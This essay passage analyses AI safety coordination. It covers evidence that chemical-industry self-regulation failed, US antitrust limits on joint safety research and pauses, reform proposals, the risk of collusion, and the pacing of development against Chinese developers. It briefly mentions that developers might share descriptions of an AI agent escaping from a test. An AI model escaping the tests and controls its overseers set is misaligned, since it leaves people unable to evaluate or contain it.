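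*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. It used the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government to compare members' plants with others of similar size in the same industry. Between 1987 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared members' plants with statistically similar ones and estimated that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%.

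The accord does have two advantages over Responsible Care. It provides for outside auditors from the start, and six companies can watch one another more easily than well over a hundred. But researchers could expose the failure of Responsible Care only because a law had made every factory publish the same figures. Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI safety, so if the accord had as little effect, it might take much longer to find out.

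### What American antitrust law allows

Developers that want to go further have to consider competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal per se, so good intentions and good results are no defence. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

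Felstead thinks most joint safety research would survive a challenge, and is more worried about pauses. He works through four kinds of pause that Alaga and Schuett had proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Adding his views on other activities gives roughly this picture:

| What developers do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Design tests together, test each other's models or report incidents to each other | Probably lawful |
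| Exchange safety findings along with prices or release dates | Risky, because it could help them to collude |
| Pause individually, with no agreement | Probably lawful |
| Each promise the same auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Doubtful, though they could argue for the rule of reason |
| Agree with each other to pause | Very risky, because it looks like restricting output |
| Pause because a law requires it | Lawful |
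| Agree on minimum prices to pay for safety research | Illegal |

An agreement among companies to spend a minimum amount on safety is probably one of the doubtful cases. It concerns research, but it would also limit how much each company could spend on improving its products, so a customer could argue that it restricts competition.

Companies can already reduce the antitrust risk of ordinary joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to a joint research venture. If the partners notify the government of the venture, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages instead of three times that amount. The act covers joint experiments and model testing, but not agreements that restrict what the partners sell.

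This makes the law a weak excuse for doing little joint research. Companies that wanted to build shared tests or study the same dangerous behaviour together could do so now. Legal uncertainty can still deter a cautious company, as Felstead argues. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal authorities approve of a project. In December 2024 the federal authorities also withdrew the guidelines that had explained how they judged collaborations. Those guidelines included safety zones, such as one for partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%, but the leading developers are probably too big to have qualified for that one.

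Felstead discusses several reforms. Congress could amend the 1993 act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, provided the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. It could also pass a law modelled on a 2015 one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for the risks of frontier models. Without waiting for Congress, the authorities could issue new guidelines, or developers could ask the Justice Department for its opinion of a particular plan.

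Companies might use an exemption to collude. A committee that meets to decide which models are too dangerous to release would discuss release dates and product features, which a cartel would also want to discuss. If three developers each held back a model for two months, customers would pay for older models in the meantime, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the developers were acting out of concern for safety or for profit. Max von Thun warned against such a "safety cartel". Felstead himself accepts that the industry already shows signs of concentration, and does not want to exempt developers from scrutiny.

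Some kinds of cooperation carry a much greater risk of collusion than others. A description of how an AI agent escaped from a test is of little use for raising prices, so an antitrust exemption for sharing such information would carry little risk. Permission to agree on pauses would be far more useful to a cartel. A pause ordered by a regulator would be safer, because companies would not have to agree on anything and could not set its length.

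### Pacing

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated research. In their letter, which thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* prints in full, they described every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they disagreed about what should come next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer companies to design the mechanisms before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

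The government had already shown that it could hold companies back. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures applied to one company at a time and followed few published rules, so they did not give rivals the assurance that an agreement would. They also affected releases, which anyone can see, whereas a limit on development would have to cover unreleased models. Inspectors would need to know which training runs were using a company's processors and what the resulting models could do.

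Racing models suggest that developers can keep to a slower pace if each expects the others to do so and can soon find out if they don't. Within the United States, placing evaluators at every company might be enough. But an American agreement would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are six to 12 months behind. If the American companies worked at half speed while the Chinese ones carried on as before, a six-month lead would last a year and a 12-month lead would last two. By then the Americans would have delayed their own progress by six or 12 months, respectively. Slowing by a different amount would change how long the lead lasted, but not the total delay possible before it was gone.

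Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment, but by this reckoning a purely American agreement would give him a year at best. He might get longer if Chinese developers slowed down once they had fewer American advances to learn from. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei implies for this reason. The United States could also gain time by further restricting China's supply of advanced chips, which both men support. Otherwise the companies would need the third step, an agreement with China, where an American evaluator would be least likely to get a desk.
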